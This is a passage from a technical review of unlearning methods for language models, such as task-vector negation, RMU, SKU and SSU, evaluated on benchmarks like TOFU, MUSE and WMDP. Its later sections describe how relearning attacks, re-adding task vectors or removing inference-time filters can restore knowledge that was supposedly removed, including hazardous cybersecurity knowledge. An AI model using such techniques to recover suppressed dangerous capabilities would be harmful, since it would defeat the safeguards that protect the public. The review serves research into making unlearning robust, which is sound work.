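Cai and colleagues later ran plain negation on the same news articles and got the opposite result. They used the forget-only edit, which measures the vector from the base model, and subtracted the full vector. They also trained at ten times Lee and colleagues' learning rate, so each step could move a weight about ten times as far.

The table puts their scores on the same 0 to 100 scale. PerTA is their own method, which gives each weight its own coefficient.

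| Model, news articles | Passages | Questions | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.9 | 64.4 | 55.5 |
| Retrained | 20.2 | 32.8 | 56.0 |
| Plain negation, λ = 1 | 10.9 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| PerTA, gradients | 17.6 | 38.8 | 41.6 |
| PerTA, squared gradients | 19.1 | 38.5 | 46.4 |
| NPO | 37.4 | 62.2 | 52.1 |
| NPO with retain-set training | 49.4 | 64.2 | 52.5 |

On the news articles, plain negation left the model unable to answer questions about either set. When asked a forget-set question about a tour guide in Rome, the edited model produced a string of ones and full stops. When asked a retain-set question about the half-life of a plutonium isotope, it began with "100.0.1" and then repeated "The United". On TOFU, the same edit had damaged the model's knowledge of the retained authors but left most general knowledge intact. The news articles are longer and more varied than TOFU's short answers,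 so training on them may change more of what the model needs to write at all.

An automatic detector gave the unlearned model's forget-set answers a 68.5% average probability of not being gibberish, compared with 80.0% for the original model's. The 68.5% figure seems too high, which suggests that researchers should read a sample of the outputs as well as compute scores.

PerTA came much closer to the retrained model. When asked about the tour guide, it gave a made-up name, roughly as a model never trained on the article would, and it got the half-life right. The version with squared gradients lowered the score by 25.9 points on questions about the forget set and by 9.1 points on the retain set. This is a better separation than the random split of the articles would suggest. Two news stories in the same style can still contain quite different names and events, which gives an edit differences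 to act on that two photographs of trees lack.

It is unclear how much of this comes from PerTA's separate coefficients and how much from subtracting less, as on TOFU. Cai and colleagues do not report results for a halved vector on the news articles.

Their experiment also does not show which of the two explanations for the MUSE results is correct, because it changed both the kind of vector and the amount subtracted. A test that separated these changes would apply both kinds of vector to the same original model at a range of coefficients. The TOFU results of Rezaei and colleagues suggest that a reinforced-model vector can be substantial and still point partly in the wrong direction.

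NPO brought every score to 0 in the experiments of Lee and colleagues but left the score for questions almost unchanged in those of Cai and colleagues. The original models in the two experiments score within a point of each other, and both experiments used a learning rate of 0.00001, so other details of the training must matter a great deal. Results from different papers should therefore be compared with caution, and neither experiment alone can establish how well a method, including negation, works on news articles.

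### Forgotten and retained questions in one prompt

In the tests so far, the model answers one question at a time. A real user might ask about two articles at once, only one of which the model is supposed to have forgotten. In *SEPS*, Jeung, Yoon and No (2025) designed a measure called separability for such cases.

They put one question from the forget set and one from the retain set into the same prompt, in both orders, and score each answer from 0 to 1 for how much of the true answer it contains. The score combines word overlap, similarity of meaning and the judgement of another language model. They then average over the two orders:

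separability = average score on retained questions − average score on forgotten questions

Suppose a model scores 0.7 on the retained question and 0.3 on the forgotten one when the forgotten question comes first, and 0.6 and 0.2 when the order is reversed. The averages are 0.65 and 0.25, so the separability is the difference, 0.40. A negative difference counts as 0.

On TOFU, many methods that did well on single questions did badly on this test. Jeung and colleagues found that after gradient ascent or NPO, including one question about a forgotten author in the same prompt lowered the score on a retained question to about the level of a forgotten one. Methods that train a model to reply "I don't know" had a different problem, because the model was trained on only one question at a time. Training on prompts that mix both kinds of question raised the separability of the "I don't know" approach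 to about 0.55 on the easiest TOFU task, compared with 0.28 for the best earlier method.

They tested negation on MUSE, starting from the original models that Lee and colleagues had released, but did not report results for it on TOFU. They largely followed the MUSE settings, so they probably used the reinforced-model edit, but with a coefficient of 5. Negation had a separability of 0.10 on the books, the highest of the seven methods they tried there, and 0 on the news articles, where no method scored above 0.01.

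Negation seems to have distinguished poorly between retained and forgotten questions even when they were asked one at a time, so mixing them may not explain these figures. On single questions about the books, it scored 0.338 for utility and 0.774 for forgetting. If forgetting is 1 minus the average score on forgotten questions, as it is on TOFU, then the forgotten questions scored 0.226. That is 0.112 below the utility score, almost the same gap as in mixed prompts. On news, the edited model scored 0.311 on retained questions and 0.520 on forgotten ones, so it did better on what it was supposed to have forgotten.

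Lee and colleagues' scores give a rough idea of what would count as success. The first two rows of this table are calculated from their word-overlap scores on single questions. The last two rows come from Jeung and colleagues, who combine several measures, so small differences between the two pairs of rows mean little.

| Score on retained questions minus score on forgotten ones | Books | News |
|---|---|---|
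| Original, single questions | 0.08 | −0.09 |
| Retrained, single questions | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| Negation with λ = 5, single questions | 0.11 | −0.21 |
| Negation with λ = 5, mixed prompts | 0.10 | 0 |

Even the retrained model scores well below 1, but negation's score is much closer to the original model's than to the retrained model's. Its separability of 0.10 on the books could mean that negation did not really distinguish the novels from the encyclopedia any more than the original model already did.

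Jeung and colleagues do not give scores for the original models on their own measures, so it is hard to tell how much effect the coefficient of 5 had. A forgotten-question score of 0.226 on the books seems low for a model that could recite them, which suggests that the larger coefficient had some effect. They also list a forgetting score of 0 for some models that had collapsed, although such models give no correct answers and should score close to 1. I therefore put more weight on the general pattern than on any particular figure.

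### Removing one book after another

Copyright claims arrive over time, so a developer who uses negation may have to subtract repeatedly. Dou and colleagues studied this with books from Project Gutenberg, whose works are mostly out of copyright. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct on ten books for one pass, then made the models forget one book at a time. They made Llama forget all ten, starting with *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes*, with *Pride and Prejudice* fifth and *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* eighth. They stopped at six books with Mistral because many of the methods they were comparing had collapsed by then.

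In the plain version of repeated negation, the engineer fine-tunes the latest model on the next book and subtracts the change. If θ_t is the model after request t, then

θ_t = θ_(t−1) − (θ_ft − θ_(t−1)) = 2θ_(t−1) − θ_ft

where θ_ft is the model θ_(t−1) after fine-tuning on the new book.

The formula suggests one way damage could build up. Suppose the first subtraction makes the model slightly worse at writing English. The second book is also in English, so fine-tuning on it repairs some of this damage, and the new task vector contains the repair as well as the book. Subtracting that vector applies the repair in reverse, which adds to the damage. If fine-tuning repairs a fraction r of the damage, subtraction multiplies the damage by 1 + r. With r = 0.3, the damage from the first request would be about 3.7 times as large after six requests and 10.6 times as large after ten, even if the later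 books did no harm of their own. This calculation assumes that the effects stay proportional, but it shows how a model could work well enough through several requests and then deteriorate quickly.

Measuring every vector from the same fixed model would avoid this feedback, because no vector would include repairs to earlier damage. The forget-only edit does this when the developer still has the base model. The vectors would still overlap, however, because ten novels share a lot of ordinary narrative prose, and the developer would subtract some of it ten times.

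Dou and colleagues' method, Stable Sequential Unlearning (SSU), instead changes the fine-tuning stage. It still subtracts a task vector at the end, but computes that vector differently in two ways.

One change is to add random labels. SSU splits the book into prompts and their continuations, and trains on the correct pairs together with mismatched ones, in which a prompt from one part of the book precedes a continuation from another. The loss is a weighted sum:

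L = ε₁L_correct + ε₂L_mismatched

Dou and colleagues describe the mismatched pairs as noise that prevents overfitting and makes unlearning more stable. The pairs may also reduce copying more directly. A model trained on them learns to produce text from the book after any prompt from it, so subtracting the vector should make all of the book's text less likely after such prompts, not just the correct continuation. This could also remove more of the style that the book shares with other books.

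The other change is to update only some of the weights. SSU computes the gradient of this loss and updates the weights whose gradient is at least a threshold γ. Every other weight stays fixed, so its entry in the task vector is zero. This limits how much of the model each request can alter.

Unlike PerTA, SSU needs no retain set, which helps developers who can't assemble a representative sample of everything the model should keep. But it can't detect when a weight also matters to other text. A weight with a large gradient on *Pride and Prejudice* may be just as important for every other novel of the period, and SSU will edit it anyway. The threshold also may not prevent the feedback described above, because weights damaged by an earlier subtraction may have large gradients on the next book.

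To measure copying, Dou and colleagues cut each book into pieces of 200 tokens, gave the model the first 100 tokens of each piece, and compared its continuation with the rest. They did this for the book they had just removed, for the books they had removed earlier, and for 200 pieces from 100 other books that the model was not supposed to forget. They also tested general ability with MMLU and MT-Bench, a test of conversation.

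The paper reports that SSU avoided collapse, balanced forgetting and general ability better than the methods it was compared with, and consistently did better than NPO. The random labels and the selection of weights contributed in different ways. The paper also tests two approaches that leave the weights unchanged: an instruction not to reproduce copyrighted text, and MemFree decoding, which checks each new token against a stored list of forbidden sequences and chooses another if it would complete one. Neither reduced the risk of infringement enough, and MemFree misses copying that is not consecutive.

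The experiment has no model retrained without the book to set a target level of overlap, so less overlap with the book counts as better. The books are so widely available that both models were probably trained on at least the famous ones during pretraining, before fine-tuning. This makes the task more realistic than MUSE in one respect, because the model has to forget text that may have appeared many times and much earlier in its training. But fine-tuning trained the models on that text again, and the experiment does not separate what they learned in the two stages.

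Dou's (2024) master's thesis on the same method, *Investigating the Feasibility of Mitigating Potential Copyright Infringement*, is more cautious than the earlier paper. The earlier paper's abstract says that SSU achieves an effective trade-off between forgetting and general ability, while the thesis says that it "sometimes" does and is not a cure-all for copyrighted material. Dou concludes that unlearning does not yet fully satisfy a takedown request.

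## Experiments on hazardous knowledge

In the tests with invented authors, novels and news articles, researchers added most of the material to the model themselves in a final stage of fine-tuning. They therefore had the complete forget set and a copy of the model from before that stage. Knowledge that could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer network enters a model during pretraining, from textbooks, research papers, manuals and forum posts that nobody has listed. A developer who wants to subtract this knowledge lacks most of what the earlier experiments relied on.

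### Knowledge absorbed in pretraining

When the target is hazardous knowledge, the forget set is only a sample of the texts that contain it. A developer can collect papers on a dangerous subject, but the same facts also appear in other documents. Subtracting what the model learned from the sample needs to weaken what it learned from those documents too. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work which found that unlearning methods struggle without access to all the relevant training data.

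Some of the sample may also be new to the model. If a technical paper appeared only once among trillions of words of training data, the model may retain very little of it, and fine-tuning on the paper would mostly teach new facts. Negation would then subtract knowledge that the original model never had and leave in place whatever it had learned from other sources.

The forget-only edit is not available either, because it requires a base model that was never trained on the material. If the knowledge comes from pretraining, the only such model may be one with random weights. A developer who keeps checkpoints could measure the vector from an early one, as Rezaei and colleagues did for TOFU. But hazardous facts may occur throughout the pretraining corpus, and on TOFU, using a much older checkpoint did more damage to the model's knowledge of the retained authors.

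No one can measure how a retrained model would score, either. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) calls retraining infeasible here and uses random-guessing accuracy instead, though it acknowledges that a retrained model would probably score higher. General knowledge of biology helps rule out wrong answers about a dangerous virus, just as the retrained classifier in the CIFAR-10 experiment correctly classified cat images that were not in its training data. Reducing the score to chance may therefore be over-unlearning.

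### The WMDP benchmark

The usual test is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which Li and colleagues built for more than $200,000. Academics and technical consultants wrote multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The original paper reports 4,157 questions, but later work uses a smaller set. *ICCU* (2026) lists 3,668, with 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Every question has four options, so guessing scores 25%.

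The questions cover knowledge that leads up to the most dangerous information, is closely related to it or forms one component of it. They leave out the most dangerous information itself, since publishing it would help attackers, and the writers also removed anything sensitive or subject to export controls. The assumption is that a model that loses the surrounding knowledge will also lose the most dangerous information. To check utility, researchers usually run MMLU, which has roughly 14,000 questions in 57 subjects.

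Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with malicious use. A high score does not prove that a model is dangerous, because the model may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan. The inference from a low score is reasonable for an unedited model but much weaker after unlearning, when a low score can also mean that the edit has blocked the answers without removing the knowledge.

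In *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026) lowered the cybersecurity score of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, from 43.1% to 26.5%, almost chance, without changing its weights. Their method, GUARD-IT, compares each question with a stored set of forbidden topics. If the question matches, GUARD-IT rotates the model's activations (the numbers passing between its layers) away from a direction associated with that topic. Everything the model knew stays in its weights, and anyone who removes the stored set gets the original model back.

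The result can also depend on the task used to test the model. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) used the WMDP questions in three tasks to compare NPO with representation misdirection (RMU), the unlearning method associated with the benchmark. RMU lowered the success rate in all three tasks. NPO lowered it in two but raised it in the third, where the model had to generate its answer.

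### Plain negation on WMDP

Few papers seem to have tried plain negation on this benchmark. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (Yan, Liu and Jiang, 2025) includes it as a baseline for PRISM, the method the paper introduces. PRISM trains a model against the forget set and tries to make the result robust to small changes in the model's weights and activations. The paper tests negation on two models.

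They used the reinforced-model edit and list a strength of 512 for both models. This is the same puzzling figure as in MUSE, and again the formula has no coefficient. The biology column below gives accuracy on WMDP's biology questions.

| Edit | Llama-2-7B: biology | Llama-2-7B: MMLU | Ministral-8B: biology | Ministral-8B: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.9% | 41.8% | 55.2% | 64.0% |
| Plain negation | 48.3% | 42.3% | 62.8% | 53.3% |
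| NPO | 24.7% | 23.0% | 24.7% | 23.0% |
| NPO with retain-set training | 35.6% | 32.1% | 48.8% | 46.3% |
| PRISM | 25.1% | 26.2% | 32.3% | 38.5% |

Negation had essentially no effect on Llama, whose score fell by 0.6 points, well within chance variation for 1,273 questions. On Ministral, it had the reverse of the intended effect, making the model worse in general and apparently better at the hazardous questions.

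The rise on Ministral is hard to explain, because MMLU contains biology questions too. The baseline may be wrong. Yan and colleagues report the same overall WMDP score, 39.3%, for both unedited models, which would be an odd coincidence because the models differ by 22 points on MMLU. Gradient ascent with retain-set training also seems to raise Ministral's overall score, to 42.4%, even though it lowers the biology score. If the unedited biology score is wrong as well, negation could have had almost no effect on it or even lowered it slightly.

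Negation lowered Ministral's accuracy by 10.7 points on MMLU and by 15.8 points on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. Yan and colleagues still summarise the result as preserved utility without forgetting. Their summary scores don't show the loss because they rank each edited model only against the other edited models. Negation damaged Ministral less than the other methods did, so it gets a 1 for utility. It also forgot the least, so it gets a 0 for unlearning, and it would get a 0 even if it had forgotten a good deal, as long as the other methods forgot more.

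One reason not to treat these results as conclusive about negation is that the strength of the edit is uncertain. In the same researchers' test on the Harry Potter novels, negation left every reported score within 0.001 points of the original model's, as if they had subtracted almost nothing, whereas on Ministral the edit clearly changed the model. Reporting scores across a range of coefficients would settle the question of strength.

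The forget set is also a poor match for the test. It consists of paraphrased WMDP biology questions and prompts from two collections of harmful requests, SORRY-Bench and HEx-PHI. Questions contain much less of the relevant science than research papers do, so a vector trained on questions may mostly capture how people ask for dangerous information. Some of the training material closely resembled the test questions, which should have made forgetting easier to detect, but negation still did not convincingly lower the score.

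Subtracting task vectors was the slowest method compared on Llama. Training the reinforced model and finding the best setting took 372 minutes, about nine times as long as PRISM.

The other rows of the table also need caution. After NPO, both models scored 24.7% on biology and 23.0% on MMLU. *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026) reports the same two scores, to within rounding, for RMU in a separate experiment. Different models are unlikely to agree so closely unless they all choose the same letter for every question. These models probably lost the ability to take the test, so their scores are weak evidence of what they know about biology.

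### RMU and the methods of 2026

RMU trains a model to scramble its own internal representation of hazardous text. The engineer picks a layer and draws a random direction u, which stays fixed. Training then minimises

L = ‖a_new(hazardous) − c·u‖² + λ‖a_new(harmless) − a_old(harmless)‖²

where a_new and a_old are the layer's activations in the edited and original models, averaged over the words of the text. The first term pushes the activations for hazardous text towards the meaningless point c·u, where c sets how far out that point lies. The second keeps the activations for harmless text where they were, and λ here sets the weight of that term and has nothing to do with the coefficient in negation. Negation has no counterpart to the second term.

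The best comparison of RMU with recent methods uses Zephyr-7B and WMDP's cybersecurity questions. The first three rows of this table come from Turani and colleagues, and the last two come from *CALIBURN* (2026).

| Method on Zephyr-7B | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.1% | 58.9% |
| RMU | 28.2% | 57.5% |
| GUARD-IT | 26.5% | 58.1% |
| NPO, one pass | 40.1% | 56.8% |
| NPO, three passes | 36.9% | 55.3% |

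RMU lowered the hazardous score by 14.9 points and the MMLU score by 1.4. *Contrastive Representation Shaping* reports a cybersecurity score of 26.0% for a modified version of a method related to NPO. The modified method's combined score for forgetting and utility was 0.674, compared with 0.677 for RMU. Newer methods have therefore roughly matched or slightly outperformed RMU on this model.

RMU and negation can't be compared directly, because Yan and colleagues do not give a WMDP score for RMU and they tested negation on different models and a different subject. Still, RMU lowered the score by 14.9 points and negation by 0.6, a gap large enough to suggest that RMU is far better at lowering WMDP scores, at least when an engineer sets it up well.

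RMU's results depend heavily on how well it is set up. In the *Null-Space* experiment, RMU lowered the biology score from 63.6% to 24.7%, but MMLU also fell, from 57.7% to 23.0%. The paper's own method lowered the biology score to 27.3% and kept MMLU at 56.5%. When Yan and colleagues applied RMU to the Harry Potter novels, the model's score on questions about the retain set fell from 69.4 to 14.9. Because RMU sets the standard in some experiments and severely damages the model in others, a negation result from a single configuration also deserves caution.

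### Damage to neighbouring subjects

Most sentences in a research paper about a dangerous virus could also appear in a paper about a harmless one. They describe laboratory methods, report measurements and cite other work, using the ordinary vocabulary of biology. The training loss counts every word, so fine-tuning a copy of the model on such papers improves its command of this ordinary scientific writing as well as the hazardous details. Subtracting the resulting task vector from the original model makes it worse at both.

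Theory therefore predicts that accuracy will fall most in subjects close to the target, such as college biology, medicine and virology, and hardly at all in law or history. *Task Vector Bases* (2025) offers a proof that negation does little harm to other tasks when their vectors are nearly perpendicular to the one being subtracted, but the vectors for hazardous and ordinary virology are unlikely to be.

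The MMLU average is a poor measure of such damage. Suppose an edit lowered accuracy by 30 points in three biology-related subjects and left the other 54 unchanged. The average over subjects would fall by only 1.6 points, even though the model would be much less useful to a biologist.

Yan and colleagues report only the overall MMLU score for negation, so their experiment cannot test the prediction. Work on other methods has begun to report subjects separately. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) gives scores for college biology and college medicine as well as the full MMLU score, and *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) gives four models separate scores for the hazardous questions, neighbouring material and general knowledge.

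*Null-Space* also reports MMLU accuracy on what appear to be subjects adjacent to the target. Unlearning cybersecurity lowered accuracy by 3.0 points on these subjects but by only 0.2 points on MMLU as a whole. A larger loss on adjacent subjects is the predicted pattern, although this method was built to protect other knowledge. Unlearning biology caused about equal losses, 1.0 points on the adjacent subjects and 1.2 points on MMLU as a whole.

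*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* used NPO to make one model forget WMDP's biology material and another forget its cybersecurity material. Both models lost accuracy on the chemistry questions, though neither had been trained to forget chemistry. The RMU model, which had unlearned biology and cybersecurity together, kept roughly its original chemistry score. Plain negation is no more selective than NPO about which words to forget, so it probably does similar damage.

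A developer could test the prediction by making one vector from hazardous papers and another from harmless papers in the same field, then subtracting each from a separate copy of the model. If both edits lowered the WMDP score by the same amount, the forgetting would come from losing general biology knowledge. Adding back a multiple of the harmless vector might also help by restoring some of the shared language, much as the retain vector does in the method of Rezaei and colleagues.

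### Harmful answers and the SKU method

Other research uses negation to stop models from giving harmful answers. A model can stop answering dangerous requests without any change in what it knows. *CLUE* (2025), for instance, treats knowledge and behaviour as separate unlearning tasks, using WMDP for knowledge and PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of harmful questions and answers, for behaviour.

In *Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning*, Liu, Dou and colleagues (2024) first tested plain subtraction. They fine-tuned three models on harmful answers from PKU-SafeRLHF and subtracted the resulting weight changes. With Llama-2-7B, the share of harmful answers fell from 57% to 35%, which they considered inadequate. They concluded that the fine-tuning stage needed more careful design and developed Selective Knowledge negation Unlearning (SKU), which uses three kinds of training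 to build a deliberately bad model and then subtracts the weight changes.

1. Train the model to give the harmful answer that belongs to each harmful question. Plain negation does only this.
2. Train it to answer each harmful question with harmful answers to other questions, chosen at random.
3. Train it on ordinary questions so that its predictions move away from the original model's.
4. Subtract the resulting task vector from the original model.

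The model learns from the first three at the same time, through a weighted sum of three losses. The second teaches the model to produce harmful text of any kind in response to a harmful question. This broadens what the vector contains, much as the mismatched passages of Dou and colleagues did for books.

The third is meant to have the opposite effect after subtraction. If training makes the bad model worse at ordinary questions, moving in the opposite direction should help protect the answers to them. Taken literally, the signs in the published formulas would instead keep the bad model's predictions close to the original model's. That could also protect ordinary answers, because the vector would then affect them less, so it is unclear from the good results which version was used.

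GPT-4 classified each answer as harmful or not harmful. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, and lower values indicate more fluent output.

| Model and edit | Harmful answers, training questions | Harmful answers, new questions | Perplexity, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-2.7B, none | 54% | 58% | 31.5 |
| OPT-2.7B, plain negation | 29.5% | 23.5% | 37.6 |
| OPT-2.7B, SKU | 3% | 4% | 25.5 |
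| Llama-2-7B, none | 57% | 55% | 19.8 |
| Llama-2-7B, plain negation | 35% | 39% | 72.2 |
| Llama-2-7B, SKU | 3% | 3.5% | 24.9 |
| Llama-2-13B, none | 55.5% | 56.5% | 19.5 |
| Llama-2-13B, plain negation | 37% | 38% | 26.4 |
| Llama-2-13B, SKU | 3% | 4% | 24.3 |

SKU did almost as well on new questions as on those used in training, so it had changed a general pattern in the model's answers. Gradient ascent produced even fewer harmful answers, 1% or 2%, but the model's perplexity on ordinary questions rose above 1,000.

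Most of the improvement came from the mismatched answers. When Liu and colleagues left them out, the harmful rate on Llama-2-7B rose from 3% to 28.5%, not far below the 35% for plain negation. Leaving out the training on ordinary questions raised the harmful rate only to 5.5%, but it also raised perplexity from 24.9 to 30.5.

Perplexity makes SKU look better than it is, because a fluent answer can still be a bad one. Liu and colleagues also used BLEURT, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, to compare each edited model's ordinary answers with the original model's. The unedited Llama-2-7B scored 0.85, SKU −1.21, plain negation −1.34 and gradient ascent −2.12, so SKU's answers were only slightly closer to the original's than plain negation's were. The measure may be too strict, since a model fine-tuned only on harmless data scored −0.85.

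These figures do not measure what the models still know. A model that no longer gives instructions in response to harmful questions may still answer multiple-choice questions on the same subject correctly, and Liu and colleagues did not test this. They also did not try jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and they acknowledge that SKU's resistance to them is unknown.

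## Tests that try to recover what was forgotten

Neither SKU's low rate of harmful answers nor a low score on WMDP shows whether a model has lost the underlying knowledge. To find out, researchers try to recover the knowledge, usually by relearning.

### A relearning test with a control

A fair test needs facts that the relearning data doesn't contain. The evaluator splits the forget set into two parts so that nobody could work out the facts in one from the other. They fine-tune the unlearned model on the first part and test it on the second, then do the same with a retrained model, using the same number of steps. If the unlearned model recovers more of the held-out facts than the retrained model, its weights must still have contained something about them, so the unlearning was at least partly suppression. If the two models do equally well, the test has found no trace of the facts, though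 a longer or better-designed test might.

A linear model shows why held-out facts are informative. Suppose the correct scores on two forget-set questions, A and B, are 3 and 5. These numbers were chosen at random, so knowing one doesn't help predict the other. The inputs are similar, so training that raises the score on A by 1 also raises the score on B by 0.8. An unlearning method lowers both scores by 4, to −1 and 1. Relearning A raises its score by 4 and the score on B by 3.2, so B ends at 4.2. If a retrained model starts at 0 on both questions and learns A, its score on B ends at 2.4.

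If the correct score on B had been 9, the unlearned model would end at 8.2 and the retrained model still at 2.4. Only the unlearned model's answer depends on the correct score on B, which the relearning data did not include.

Fast relearning proves little without the retrained model for comparison. Language models can learn a few short biographies quickly whether or not they have seen them before. Relearning can also repair damage that has nothing to do with hidden knowledge. In the earlier two-weight example, full subtraction left the weights at (0, 0.5) and lowered the output on the forget input from 1 to 0. Fine-tuning that model on the retain input alone moves the weights to (0.36, 0.98) and raises the output on the forget input to 0.36. The retrained model outputs 0.6 on the same input without ever having trained on it, so the rise, which could be mistaken for a returning memory, only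 corrects part of the over-unlearning.

### Adding the vector back

Negation is easy to undo with the task vector. The edited model is θ − λτ, so adding λτ restores the original model exactly, including everything it had learned about the forget set. But the vector came from training on the forget set and contains information about it, so this recovery doesn't show that the knowledge remained in the edited weights.

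Restoring a forgotten answer by adding the task vector back does not prove that the answer was only suppressed. In the two-weight model with unrelated forget and retain inputs, the original weights were (1, 1) and the task vector was (1, 0). Subtracting the vector left (0, 1), exactly the weights of the retrained model. Adding (1, 0) to these weights brings the forgotten answer back, even though the retrained model never saw the forget data and so had nothing to suppress. Recovery of this kind is always possible, because some vector turns any model into any other model of the same shape.

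Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, train a LoRA adapter to make a language model forget. The adapter stays separate from the model, and they see a practical benefit in this, since disabling the adapter leaves the original model intact. Disabling it adds no information, whereas undoing a merged edit requires supplying the missing vector.

Because the edit can be reversed, it still matters which files a developer keeps. A developer who keeps the task vector, the reinforced model or the original model still has the deleted data's influence on disk. Releasing the model both before and after the edit makes that influence available to others, since the difference between the two sets of weights is the vector multiplied by λ.

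### Bringing back words that the relearning data leaves out

In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested whether relearning could recover specific words absent from the relearning data. On TOFU, they used gradient ascent to make a small language model, Phi-1.5, forget ten authors. They chose one book by each author, set aside every question that mentioned its title, and fine-tuned the unlearned model on some of the other questions.

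One of the authors had written "Promise by the Seine" and "Le Petit Sultan". When the prompt mentioned "Promise by the Seine", the original model answered "Le Petit Sultan", while the unlearned model answered "Tensor Law". After relearning on questions that mentioned only "Promise by the Seine", the model answered "Le Petit Sultan" again.

That title would be very hard to guess, and Hu and colleagues checked that the relearning data was not enough to infer the missing words. The result is therefore good evidence of suppression, even without a retrained model for comparison. The success rate was above 70% after light unlearning and fell as unlearning went further. More relearning did not always help, since on TOFU the success rate dropped after about 40 steps.

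A similar test used Llama-2-7B and Harry Potter, with an unlearning method that trains the model on alternative answers. Relearning on excerpts that never mentioned Hermione Granger brought her name back. This is weaker evidence about the forget set, because Llama-2 almost certainly learned her name in pretraining, so a copy never fine-tuned on the novels would probably know it too.

Hu and colleagues also found that fine-tuning models on general public articles related to WMDP questions could restore useful answers to questions the models had unlearned. In this experiment they tested gradient ascent, two variants of it that protect other knowledge, NPO and a method called SCRUB. They do not list negation among the methods.

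Deeb and Roger (2024) used the same general design, in which a model relearns one group of forgotten facts and is tested on another. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) repeats their experiment in two toy settings. In one, a simple classifier unlearns two groups of points on a plane, and relearning the second group restores 93% of the original performance on the first. In the other, a tiny language model with a three-token vocabulary recovers 73%. Both experiments study relearning in general and do not test negation. They also need a control, because a classifier that learns one group of points may generalise to another it never saw.

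### When the relearning data is the forget set

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) report in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* that many models regain almost all of their accuracy on the forget set after brief relearning. One of the models they test is Yi-6B, an open model with 6 billion weights. The simpler of their two tasks uses scientific abstracts and computer code. They measure forgetting mainly by accuracy on the forget set, which was 78.9% before unlearning.

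One round of gradient ascent lowered accuracy to between 58.2% and 65.4%, depending on the learning rate. One round of fine-tuning on the whole forget set then brought accuracy back to about 77% for two of the methods, random relabelling and a version of gradient ascent that keeps the model's predictions on the retain set close to the original model's. Repeated unlearning requests could lower accuracy much further, and in some of these cases relearning still fully restored it.

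In this test, the model relearns the same material it is then tested on. Most words in a scientific abstract are also fairly predictable, so a model that had never seen these abstracts might reach a similar accuracy after the same fine-tuning. The recovery is therefore consistent with suppression but doesn't prove it.

Xu and colleagues call forgetting reversible if relearning nearly restores performance on the forget set, and catastrophic if performance on the retain set also collapses. The ideal is irreversible forgetting without collapse, which they found exceptionally hard to achieve, though they describe one case that seems to qualify. Irreversibility is a stricter standard than removal. Even a model retrained without the forget set can learn it from further training, so perfect unlearning may count as reversible under this definition.

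Xu and colleagues' comparison of recovery methods is more useful for choosing a test. When unlearning had damaged a model severely but reversibly, relearning restored the knowledge, but unusual prompts, worked examples in the prompt and low-precision rounding of the weights did not. A developer who tries only prompts could therefore mistake suppression for removal. The study covered six unlearning methods from the gradient ascent, NPO and random-label families and four others, including RMU, but it did not test negation.

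### Relearning next to a retrained model

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, come closer to a proper control. They fine-tuned several unlearned models on data from the retain set, the forget set or both, and did the same to a model labelled "Retain". This is apparently the retrained model, since its scores nearly match those Cai and colleagues reported for a retrained model of the same size.

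The table shows extraction strength on TOFU's forget set, averaged over the three forget-set sizes. Extraction strength is higher when a model can reproduce an answer from a shorter opening. FRP, the method Chen and colleagues propose, zeroes the weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set.

| Llama-3.2 1B | Before relearning | After retain data | After forget data | After both |
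|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.081 | 0.071 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.086 | 0.284 | 0.153 | 0.401 |
| NPO | 0.126 | 0.215 | 0.197 | 0.331 |
| RMU | 0.105 | 0.412 | 0.420 | 0.742 |
| FRP | 0.055 | 0.079 | 0.071 | 0.104 |

The retrained model barely improved, even when its fine-tuning included forget-set data, so the fine-tuning was too brief to teach it much. The RMU model started close to the retrained model and rose to 0.742, about the level Cai and colleagues measured before unlearning. Testing the models only right after unlearning would have missed nearly all of this difference.

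The retain set contains nothing about the forgotten authors, yet training on it raised the gradient ascent model's extraction strength from 0.086 to 0.284. The retrained model's extraction strength did not rise. The same training also raised the gradient ascent model's utility from 0.199 to 0.598. Gradient ascent had apparently damaged the model's ability to answer questions in TOFU's format, and repairing that ability let it produce answers that were still in its weights.

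FRP resisted relearning much better than the other unlearning methods in the table, but its utility before relearning was only 0.384, compared with 0.596 for the retrained model. A setting that protected more of the retained knowledge had a utility of 0.494 and an extraction strength of 0.201 after relearning on both kinds of data.

RMU was also fragile on WMDP's cybersecurity questions. It lowered Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy from 58.3% to 47.9%, but relearning on harmless data raised it to 55.2%, recovering about 70% of the lost accuracy. Chen and colleagues did not test any version of negation in these comparisons.

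Yan and colleagues tested relearning after using NPO on the news articles in MUSE, and found that fine-tuning on a random part of the forget set could reverse the unlearning after more than 100 steps. *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (2025) combines NPO with sharpness-aware minimisation, a training technique for finding weights where small changes have little effect on the loss. The combination resisted relearning better than NPO alone on both MUSE and WMDP, including when the relearning data came from unrelated collections of news stories, maths problems and film reviews.

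### Does a larger edit resist relearning?

Earlier, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) argued that an unlearned model resists relearning better when its weights are further from the original model's. For negation, this would favour a large coefficient λ, because the distance is λ times the length of the task vector.

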